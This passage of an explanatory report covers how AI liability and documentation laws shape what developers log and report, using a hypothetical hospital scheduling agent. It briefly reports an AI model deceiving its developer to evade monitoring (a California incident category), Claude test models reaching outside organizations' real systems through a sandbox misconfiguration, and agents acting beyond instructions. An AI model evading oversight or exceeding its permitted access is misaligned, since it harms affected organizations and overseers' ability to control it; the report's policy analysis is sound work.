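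EU lawmakers later put the two ideas in separate laws. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging, and the revised Product Liability Directive contains a weaker version of the presumption. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people suing for negligence get evidence about high-risk systems, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### What the AI Act requires developers to log

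*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to automatically record events throughout their lifetime that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation. It sets minimum contents for these records only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. It doesn't mention prompts or a model's written-out reasoning, so developers of other systems have some freedom to decide which events are relevant.

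Article 19 covers the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. datenschutz notizen says that providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. They must also give the authorities access. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, such as a hospital that uses the system. Taylor Wessing notes that this duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, and Article 19 likewise covers only logs under the provider's control. If the hospital holds the logs in its own cloud account, it has to keep them.

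These rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. Most systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly.

The scheduling agent may not be a high-risk system, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes triage of emergency patients but not ordinary appointment booking. The agent might qualify if the hospital used it to rank emergency patients, or if its functions made it a medical device. Otherwise the developer could keep deleting the agent's logs after 30 days.

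Even six months is short compared with the time people take to sue. In the earlier example of 100 injured patients, keeping logs for six months would preserve them in only some of the 50 cases in which a lawyer wrote after 30 days but within a year.

The AI Act doesn't give an injured person a right to damages or to a copy of the log. Regulators who obtain a log must keep it confidential, but a patient can still ask a court to order the developer to produce its own copy.

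### Serious incidents involving general-purpose models

The AI Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2, 2026.

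Serious incidents include those that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious harm to someone's health. The patient's heart attack could therefore qualify if the agent runs on such a model. The company that trained the model would have to report it, and a different company may have built the agent.

The EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps companies show they comply, sets out more detailed requirements. Companies that sign it agree to send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, with 10 days for a death and 15 for a serious injury. They also agree to describe the chain of events, analyze the root cause, and keep the documentation for at least five years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

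The root-cause analysis is unusual among the legal requirements for AI records because it requires a company to explain a failure in writing, the kind of record lawyers most often discouraged after data breaches. The Act requires officials to keep the report confidential but doesn't create a privilege protecting the developer's copy in a lawsuit.

### The three state laws

California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin (2025). The law applies to "frontier" models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

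Under *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

The incident rules cover far less than the EU's. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

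- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

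The heart patient's lawyers could argue that the developer lost control of its agent, since the law doesn't define the phrase. But lawmakers probably didn't mean to include an agent that misjudges a full calendar while following a hospital's instructions. The suicide of a single chatbot user would also be hard to fit into any of the four categories.

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to resemble California's law. The amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. But the amended act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days.

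California's 15-day reporting period begins when a developer discovers the incident. Under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour period can begin earlier, once the developer has learned enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. That wording makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by avoiding a conclusion, a practice that the reporting duty on General Motors may have encouraged.

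New York's new oversight office can also require further information after a critical safety incident, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It could use that power to ask for logs or an analysis of causes, neither of which the Act currently requires.

JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the annual independent audit the law's most important addition to the other two states' rules. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own framework and must have access to the unredacted documents. However, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer restrict the auditor's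 note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets and security, so an auditor with few notes may struggle to show later what the developer disclosed.

### Can an injured person use these reports?

All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer can't use those laws to get the reports from the agency. The exemptions don't make the developer's own copies privileged. In a federal lawsuit, a plaintiff could still request a relevant report from the developer under Rule 34 and offer it at trial as the company's own statement.

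None of the three laws gives injured people a new right to sue over a missing report, and only the state attorney general can seek the main penalties. But California and New York expressly preserve the rights and remedies people have under other laws. A patient could therefore bring an ordinary negligence claim and argue that a careful developer would have followed the statute. The judge might decide, however, that a law about catastrophes wasn't meant to protect a single patient.

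The laws also contain little about activity logs. Their most explicit retention rules cover the unredacted versions of published documents and, in Illinois, the audit report. Oddly, the main penalty provisions in California and New York list failures to publish, transmit or report, but not failure to keep the unredacted version for five years. A prosecutor might find another way to punish a developer that deleted it, but that wouldn't be easy under these statutes.

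### Disclosure under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive takes effect next, and it could matter more to the heart patient than any of these reporting laws. It applies to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. An agent released before that date generally stays under the old directive unless an update changes it substantially. A correction that May moved the start one day earlier, which closed a gap between the old and new rules.

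The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were careful. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to some property and data. Noncommercial open-source software is exempt. An injured person has three years to sue from when they learn, or reasonably should have learned, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible.

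Article 9 of the directive introduces a limited form of discovery. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the defendant to present technical evidence in an understandable form. According to the directive's preamble, disclosure can include new documents the defendant compiles from existing evidence, which goes further than US Rule 34 usually does.

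If the defendant doesn't disclose evidence as required, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the defendant can rebut the presumption. Chambers describes the presumption as a powerful incentive for manufacturers to cooperate. Unlike a US plaintiff seeking an adverse inference over lost electronic records, the claimant doesn't have to prove that the defendant meant to hide anything.

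Courts must also presume a defect when the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this type of harm, or when an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. Finally, they must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, for example because of technical complexity. This could help claimants considerably in Germany, where a judge normally has to be fully convinced of a disputed fact.

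### The hospital case with and without logs

Suppose a hospital in Munich starts using a new version of the scheduling agent in 2027, and a patient has a heart attack after a cardiology appointment is canceled. The patient gives the court medical records and evidence of the cancellation, which should be enough to make the claim plausible.

| What happened to the log | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The developer has it and discloses it | The court can see whether the agent or the clerk canceled the visit |
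| The developer has it but refuses to disclose it | The court presumes that the agent was defective |
| The developer deleted it on day 30, with no duty to keep it | The nondisclosure presumption probably doesn't apply, but the patient can argue that proof is now excessively difficult |
| The law required the agent to have logging, and it had none | According to the preamble, the court presumes that the agent was defective |

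The third row shows the directive's main weakness. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which does not include deleted logs. The 2019 expert group would have applied its presumption to missing logs as well. Under the directive, a developer with no duty to log may therefore be better off having nothing to disclose.

The patient can still make a case without the log. The hospital's calendar may show that the agent's account canceled the visit, and the developer would have to disclose the 2% test if the court thought it relevant. Together, the calendar and the test might show that a defect is likely. The court could also treat canceling an urgent visit just to tidy a calendar as an obvious malfunction.

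Even if the court presumes that the agent was defective, it must still decide whether the defect caused the heart attack. The directive presumes that it did if the harm is typical of the defect, so a cardiologist would probably have to testify about how often a missed visit leads to a heart attack.

The log makes the dispute over the clerk much easier to resolve. If it shows that the clerk deleted the appointment by hand, the developer should win. If it shows that the clerk typed "clear the week" and the agent canceled an urgent visit without asking, the patient has a good argument that the agent was unsafe. The clerk's mistake would not reduce what the developer owes, because the directive doesn't let a manufacturer pay less when someone else also contributed to the harm.

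A developer whose product wasn't defective therefore has a stronger reason to keep logs if it might be sued in Munich than in most US courts, because without them the court may presume a defect that the developer can't disprove. An engineer's written warning is also less dangerous to the developer there, because liability doesn't depend on what the developer knew and the directive provides for compensation but not punitive damages. The warning could still help prove a defect, so the developer has some reason to avoid writing it.

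### Data protection and the duty to delete

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, allows an organization to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as it needs the data for its stated purposes. The scheduling agent's logs contain names, appointments and clues about people's illnesses, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection. California's privacy law also bars many businesses from keeping personal information longer than reasonably necessary.

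The maximum GDPR fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €400 million for keeping data too long, compared with up to €300 million for failing to keep logs under the AI Act. The AI Act's six-month minimum also does not apply if data-protection law requires something different. A cautious lawyer would probably recommend deleting most logs soon after six months.

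The GDPR allows organizations to keep data they need for legal claims. This clearly covers the heart patient's log after a lawyer has written. Keeping every patient's sessions for three years in case someone sues would be much harder to justify.

The developer could keep the full log for six months and a reduced version for three years. The reduced version might contain the time, the model version, each command and the role of the person who gave it, with a code in place of the patient's name. It would still count as personal data if the hospital could match the code to the patient, but a leak would do less harm. This version could show whether the agent or the clerk canceled the visit, but not why the agent overlooked the word "urgent".

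The GDPR can also help an injured person obtain and preserve evidence. People have a right to a copy of their personal data, normally within a month, and in 2023 the EU's highest court held that a patient can use this right to prepare a claim against a dentist. The regulation also lets people ask an organization to keep data that it no longer needs but they need for a legal claim. The Munich patient could ask the hospital in writing on day 12 to prevent the deletion on day 30, without going to court first. The request would cover only the patient's own data, not other patients' sessions or the 2% test.

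### Illinois SB 3444 and the offer of immunity

Lawmakers could also reward documentation by limiting liability. Illinois SB 3444, introduced in February 2026, would protect a frontier model's developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer published a safety protocol and a transparency report and didn't cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

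The protection would cover disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It wouldn't affect the heart patient's claim.

OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes Anthropic's objection to a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Law professors Anat Lior and Gabriel Weil also criticized the bill in the article. Lior thought it would be very hard to prove that a developer had acted intentionally, and Weil objected that developers would get nearly complete protection in return for a weak requirement.

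In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it didn't support the liability provision. It said it had backed SB 3444 as a step toward consistent national standards (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, which Illinois enacted without the immunity. SB 3444 was still in committee at its last recorded action, in March, and will lapse if lawmakers don't pass it before the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

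SB 3444 would probably have made candid records less attractive to developers, because victims would have had to prove recklessness rather than negligence. Suppose a disaster causes $2 billion in damage, and the victims have a 40% chance of winning under negligence and a 5% chance under SB 3444. Suppose also that good records of the developer's care lower those chances to 20% and 2%, while finding a warning that the developer ignored raises them to 70% and 40%.

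The good records would save the developer $400 million under negligence but only $60 million under SB 3444. The ignored warning would cost it $600 million under negligence and $700 million under SB 3444. These invented figures show how the bill could remove most of the legal reward for documenting care without reducing the danger of writing down a warning. The developer would have to publish a protocol and a report, but neither would need to include an engineer's doubts.

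### Do documentation duties remove the reward for silence?

Casper and colleagues argue that governments should require documentation even before they know which AI risks are serious. Uncertainty may be a reason to delay rules that limit what developers can do with AI, but Casper and colleagues think it strengthens the case for rules about the process developers follow, because documentation produces the missing evidence. Nine of their 15 proposals would only require developers to document things such as risk assessments, security measures or shutdown procedures.

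A duty that applies to every developer would remove the advantage a company gains by suppressing written warnings. Casper and colleagues also propose letting courts compare a defendant's documentation with that of its competitors. They found no such rule when they surveyed Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States in February 2025. Under such a rule, if three competitors had tested their agents with a full calendar and the hospital developer hadn't, a jury would see the omission.

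The argument works only if the expected penalty for leaving out a record is larger than the benefit. In the earlier example of the operating-room agent, recording a warning and then ignoring it added $1 million to the developer's expected legal costs. If the state had a 20% chance of discovering a missing record, the penalty would have to exceed $5 million to outweigh that benefit, which is more than any of the three states can impose for a single violation. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, a 3% fine under the AI Act would be $300 million, so even a 1% chance of paying it would outweigh the benefit. However, regulators may rarely impose the maximum.

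A harder objection is that developers will record only what the law lists, and the state laws make this easy. California's incident form requires a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer could complete the form without explaining what went wrong. Developers must publish summaries only of the risk assessments that their own frameworks require, so a developer can avoid summarizing a test by leaving it out of its framework.

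Casper and colleagues accept that their proposals would create some paperwork, but consider the burden small because the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work. This addresses the complaint about burden but not the one about selective records, because a duty that mostly covers what companies already write down may add little new information.

Outside checks can make selective recording harder. An Illinois auditor can compare the framework with what the company did, and California protects employees responsible for handling critical safety risks when they report certain dangers to the authorities. All three states prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that tells the public its agent is safe while staff discuss a serious danger by phone could still violate that prohibition, though investigators would need a witness willing to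 describe the calls.

Documentation duties seem most likely to work for activity logs, because a law can specify the entries and an inspector can check whether the software writes them. They can also work for tests that regulators know to ask about. They are least likely to produce candid analysis, because a statute can't specify in advance the unexpected worries an engineer should record. A requirement to explain the root cause of an incident comes closest to producing such analysis, but it applies only after the harm has happened. The hospital developer might have to explain in writing why its agent cancels urgent visits, but the engineer who suspected the fault before release would still have no legal duty to write it down.

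## What recording choices mean for oversight and learning from incidents

The heart patient has to prove what happened in one session. Engineers, regulators and outside researchers mostly want to prevent future failures, so they can sometimes do without evidence the patient needs.

### What an incident investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues divide the possible causes of an agent's failure into three groups, and one incident can involve all three. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, including its training and the code around the model. Contextual factors come from the particular job, such as an ambiguous instruction or a calendar that returns an error. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in handling the job, such as ignoring a relevant label or choosing the wrong action.

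Each record helps test only some explanations. What the hospital's staff typed can reveal an ambiguous instruction. A change log, which lists what the developer altered in each version, can reveal whether an update introduced the fault. Besides complete activity logs, Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep change logs, documentation of training and testing, and details of how the agent used each tool, such as error codes and the tool's contents before and after use. For severe incidents, they also want investigators to be able to rerun the same version of the agent.

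The table applies this approach to the canceled cardiology visit.

| Missing record | What an investigator may no longer be able to establish | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from staff | Whether a clerk told the agent to clear the week | The clerk's memory |
| The calendar's replies to the agent | Whether the calendar passed on the "urgent" label | The hospital's own calendar records |
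| The agent's written-out reasoning | Whether the agent missed the label or canceled the visit despite it | Reruns of the same version |
| Commands the agent sent | Whether the agent or a person canceled the visit | The calendar's list of changes by account |
| Version number and change log | Whether a recent update caused the fault | Old copies of the code |
| The 2% test | Whether the developer knew of the fault before release | Staff chats or testimony |
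| Monitoring flags | Whether an automated system had already detected trouble | Complaints from other hospitals |
| Draft incident report | Which explanations the engineer had already ruled out | The engineer's memory |
| Staff chats | Why the team released the agent despite the test | Testimony under oath |

Reruns are the most useful substitute engineers have for a log. Suppose the developer still has the version in use that week and simulates 5,000 full calendars. At a 2% failure rate, the agent would wrongly cancel about 100 visits. If the calendar had failed to pass on the "urgent" label in 90 of those cases, the engineers would know what to fix first. But reruns can't show whether a clerk typed "clear the week" that day. The engineers also have to know what to simulate, and without a log they might never learn that the calendar was full.

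Old records matter most when nobody noticed the failure at the time. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic tests in which Claude models were supposed to have no internet access. Somebody had misconfigured the test machines, and three models got into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents happened in April 2026, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when a competitor's disclosure led it to search its own transcripts. The two organizations it reached had noticed nothing. If Anthropic had deleted test transcripts after 30 days, it would have lost the April ones before anyone had a reason to look.

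### Why companies don't share their incidents

The AI Incident Database is a public record of harms involving AI. It covers many companies but relies mainly on news reports and voluntary submissions, so it rarely has the logs or system details an investigator needs. A developer has that information, but only about its own products.

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database expecting companies and governments to contribute their own incident data. Eight years later, they mostly haven't, and he blames product liability in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). A plaintiff has to prove harm, and an incident catalog is a list of harms. A frank account of what caused them is what a plaintiff's lawyer hopes to find in discovery, so the companies that understand a failure best are the most reluctant to document it.

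McGregor has discussed incident reporting with researchers and governments on six continents, so his account deserves some weight. But he names no company that refused to contribute because of its lawyers. Companies also have reasons besides lawsuits to keep quiet, such as embarrassment, customers' privacy and the risk of showing attackers a weakness.

He notes that many companies do collect "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and reports of flaws in a model. These can serve some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident". He advises companies to collect incident information internally and have their own lawyers help turn it into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. He is working with the organization Arcadia Impact on how to do this.

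Outsiders may learn much less from records written to limit liability. Suppose the hospital developer's lawyer reduces the engineer's account to one requirement, that the agent ask a nurse before canceling any urgent visit. A researcher who read only that wouldn't learn that a patient had been hurt or how often the agent failed, and an engineer at another company wouldn't know to test with a full calendar. If the original account stays with the lawyers, the developer may claim privilege over it, as companies have after data breaches.

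Outsiders have few sources of information beyond developers' internal records. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of the papers published by five leading AI companies from January 2020 to March 2025 dealt with high-stakes subjects such as medical use, misinformation and persuasion.

Following McGregor's advice is still much better than keeping no record, because it makes at least one company's product safer. A bug report may also be reasonable to share. "Deletes high-priority entries when the calendar is full" leaves out the heart attack but keeps the information another engineer needs. The report would still be discoverable, though, and would help the patient prove that the developer knew of the fault.

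McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because officials already know how to collect reports of software vulnerabilities and companies object less. This would cover an attacker tricking the agent into deleting appointments, but not the agent deleting them by itself.

### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration created a reporting program the next year, but pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

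NASA still runs the program, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes identifying details before adding a report to a public database. The FAA can't use a report to punish its author unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. When the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it normally waives the penalty if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days, the violation was unintentional, and the FAA had not found another one by the same pilot in the previous five years.

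These rules protect pilots from the FAA but not from lawsuits. An injured passenger can read the anonymized reports, question the pilot under oath and demand the airline's own records. Many airlines also run programs in which employees report mistakes to a committee that includes the airline and the FAA. Courts have disagreed about whether plaintiffs can obtain those reports. In 1997 a federal court in Florida protected American Airlines' reports in litigation over a crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008 a federal court in Kentucky refused to protect Comair's reports in litigation over a crash in Lexington.

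There is good evidence that people report more incidents when they are protected from punishment. In 1968, the FAA offered pilots immunity for reporting near-collisions. Reports rose sharply, then fell after it withdrew the offer. NASA has since received about two million reports.

The effect on safety is harder to measure. Flying became far safer over the same decades, but airlines also got better warning systems, engines and training. Reports also help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA already had data on 85 very close encounters between helicopters and airliners there in little more than three years.

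### Accident reports that juries can't see

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and some other transport accidents, but it doesn't decide who is legally at fault. A federal statute bars the use of the board's report on an accident as evidence in a suit for damages over that accident. This rule is meant to make companies more willing to cooperate, since the board's conclusions can't be used against them in such a suit, and to let investigators concentrate on causes instead of liability.

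The protection covers only the board's own report, which states the probable cause. The board's regulations treat its investigators' factual reports separately, and plaintiffs can use those at trial. Plaintiffs can also read the large public file of photographs, measurements and interview records, and question the investigators about facts but not their opinions. Congress put tighter limits on cockpit voice recordings, which a court can order a party to produce only if they are needed for a fair trial.

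If an AI accident board had the same rule, the heart patient couldn't show a jury the board's conclusion that the agent canceled the visit because the calendar was full. But the patient could use the board's factual account of the log and hire an expert who could reach the same conclusion, which is a reasonable compromise for someone who can afford an expert.

Companies and agencies have adopted about four in five of the board's safety recommendations, which is good evidence that its investigations lead to changes. It doesn't show that the ban on using the board's reports is the reason, because the board has never worked without one. Airlines and manufacturers also have other reasons to cooperate. The board can subpoena them, and a company that joins an investigation can contribute technical knowledge and learn about the accident early, while lawyers for the victims aren't allowed to join.

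### Hospitals' protected analysis

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 addresses damages suits more directly. Under it, a hospital can collect reports of errors, analyze them and send the results to a patient safety organization, an outside body that compares them with other hospitals' results. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain this material in discovery or use it in court, even if no lawyer was involved.

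Plaintiffs can still get the patient's medical record and any information the hospital keeps separately for other purposes. A hospital can't protect an existing document by sending a copy to a patient safety organization. The supreme courts of Kentucky and Florida have refused to protect incident reports that state law required hospitals to make. If AI law followed the same approach, a developer couldn't use the protection to withhold a report that the EU or California required.

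In the heart patient's case, the hospital could use the act to protect its own analysis of the canceled visit. The developer probably couldn't, because the act protects health care providers and a software company usually isn't one.

The evidence that the act works is mixed. In a 2019 study, the inspector general of the US health department found that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Of those hospitals, 80% said its feedback had helped prevent further harm, but they were judging their own programs.

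Other studies by the inspector general suggest that hospitals now record much more of the harm to their patients. In a sample of Medicare patients from 2008, before the act was fully working, hospitals' reporting systems captured only 14% of the harm that reviewers found. In a 2018 sample, they captured about half, although the two figures may not be fully comparable. The share of patients whom reviewers found to have been harmed changed much less, from 27% in the first sample to 25% in the second. The act may have contributed to the better reporting, but so may electronic records and pressure from regulators.

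### What AI companies could borrow

Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymized database of AI incidents, modeled on NASA's system and to be run by NIST, the US standards agency. They want disclosure to be mandatory for severe incidents.

NASA's offer may be less attractive to AI developers than to pilots. Pilots fear losing their licenses, which the FAA can promise not to take away, but developers mainly fear damages and bad publicity, and NIST can't stop a patient from suing. Anonymity would also be difficult, because readers could often guess which company had reported a failure. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments, whereas hundreds of thousands of people fly or maintain aircraft in the United States.

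Reports from individual engineers might work better than reports from companies. The engineer who suspected that the scheduling agent was unsafe could describe the full calendar without naming the developer or the hospital. Lawmakers would have to protect the engineer from being fired or sued for revealing confidential information. For most engineers, those risks are more serious than losing a license.

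The hospital law comes closest to solving the developer's problem, since it lets people explain a failure without helping a plaintiff, but the evidence that it has made patients safer is weak. A similar law for AI would also be unfair to the heart patient unless the developer had to keep the log. Other laws require hospitals to keep medical records, so an injured patient can still use those as evidence. If Congress protected AI developers' analysis but let them delete the logs after 30 days, the patient could have neither the analysis nor the logs.

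### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Much of the government oversight of AI companies in 2026 has been closer to law enforcement than to NASA's program. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*).

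On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas but can be issued without first filing a lawsuit. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that each ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026).

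Under Rule 34, the heart patient's lawyers can generally get only documents that already exist, but the FTC can also order a company to write new reports. A company that never analyzed an incident might have to analyze it for the agency. Executives who discussed a danger only by phone might have to describe the call under oath. Avoiding written records therefore offers less protection from the FTC than from a plaintiff, though it still helps the company if nobody remembers the call clearly.

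An investigation into deceptive claims can also give companies a reason to keep records. A company that advertises careful testing needs test results to prove it, but its incident log might show that the advertising was misleading. The investigating agency has to keep most of what it collects confidential, but injured people can still request the company's copies. Their lawyers often ask for everything a defendant has given a regulator, although some judges find such requests too broad.

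Companies may conclude that finding and disclosing incidents brings more subpoenas, even though, according to Capelouto and Gold, the FTC opened its investigation before one widely reported OpenAI incident. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs a White House group that in October told AI companies to give immediate notice of incidents. In 1975, pilots hesitated to report to the FAA because it could also punish them, and AI companies may hesitate for the same reason.

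### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators can see records that a company won't publish, without having to sue for them. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. It gave six of them company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company couldn't publish all its safety information because some would help attackers or competitors, and that it wanted evaluators to examine the information and publish their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, as Boero noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information.

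Redactions can leave readers with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any nonpublic information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and list important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

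METR was able to disagree with Anthropic even though the company had given it access to private material. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the risk report. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

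OpenAI announced its own program in November with four organizations, including METR. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says it will send six people for four months to study whether models try to undermine attempts to control them. It may also explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception.

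OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of organizations but argued that the program didn't fulfill Altman's promise.

None of these projects would likely find the fault in the hospital's scheduling agent, because the evaluators are looking for deception, loss of control and rapid automation of research. They can report what a company's records contain, but they can't investigate an ordinary failure that the company didn't log. In July 2026, METR outlined the questions an outside investigation of an AI agent's misconduct should answer and the access it might need. That access would be useful only if the company had kept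 the relevant records.

### Could a plaintiff subpoena the evaluators' notes?

A plaintiff suing an AI developer could probably obtain an outside evaluator's notes if they are relevant. Rule 45 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff subpoena people and organizations outside the lawsuit, and neither a confidentiality agreement nor a right to redact a public report overrides a subpoena. A judge could order the evaluator to produce the unredacted report under a protective order, so the plaintiff's lawyers might see evidence that the public can't.

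A plaintiff might not need to subpoena the evaluator to get its notes. Anthropic supplied METR's staff with equipment, and if they kept notes on it, a plaintiff could argue that Anthropic possesses or controls those notes and must produce them under Rule 34. The agreement between the two organizations could affect that argument, especially if it gives METR exclusive control of its notes.

Evaluators have some defenses against subpoenas. In *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), two professors had interviewed employees of Microsoft's rival Netscape for a book, and Microsoft subpoenaed their notes and recordings for its defense in the government's antitrust case. An appeals court upheld a lower court's refusal to enforce the subpoena, partly because academic researchers depend on confidential sources much as journalists do, and because Microsoft could question Netscape's employees itself. In 2012,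 however, the same appeals court refused to let researchers block a demand for Boston College's confidential interviews about the conflict in Northern Ireland, which British police wanted for a murder investigation.

An embedded evaluator could argue that engineers will stop talking candidly if their words may end up in court. A plaintiff could answer that the evaluator's account isn't independent, because the developer invited the evaluator in and provided the information. Rule 45 also lets a judge protect the opinions of experts whom neither side has hired, but only if no party to the lawsuit requested the study. An evaluator would find it harder to claim this protection if the developer had asked for the evaluation.

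The risk might lead evaluators to keep fewer notes, delete drafts after publication or deliver their most serious warnings in person. Company lawyers might encourage this, as lawyers did with investigators after data breaches. Security is another reason to keep fewer records. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, although it believed that attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

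But evaluators don't have the same incentives as developers. They usually wouldn't pay the damages if a model hurt someone, and their reputation depends on having evidence for what they publish. The main burden of a subpoena would be the time and legal fees. METR reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could afford lawyers more easily than a small university group.

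There is no good evidence yet about how legal risk affects embedded evaluators' notes. The programs are only weeks old, and the FTC's inquiry may provide some evidence before any private lawsuit does. The inquiry already covers METR, and Curi reported that the agency planned to send demands to other outside AI organizations.

Candid notes would matter most if an evaluator noticed a danger outside the agreed subject. Suppose an evaluator studying deception at the hospital developer came across the 2% test and warned a manager in writing. The heart patient could use that warning to prove that the developer knew of the danger. If the evaluator gave the warning over lunch instead, the patient's lawyers would first have to find out about the conversation.
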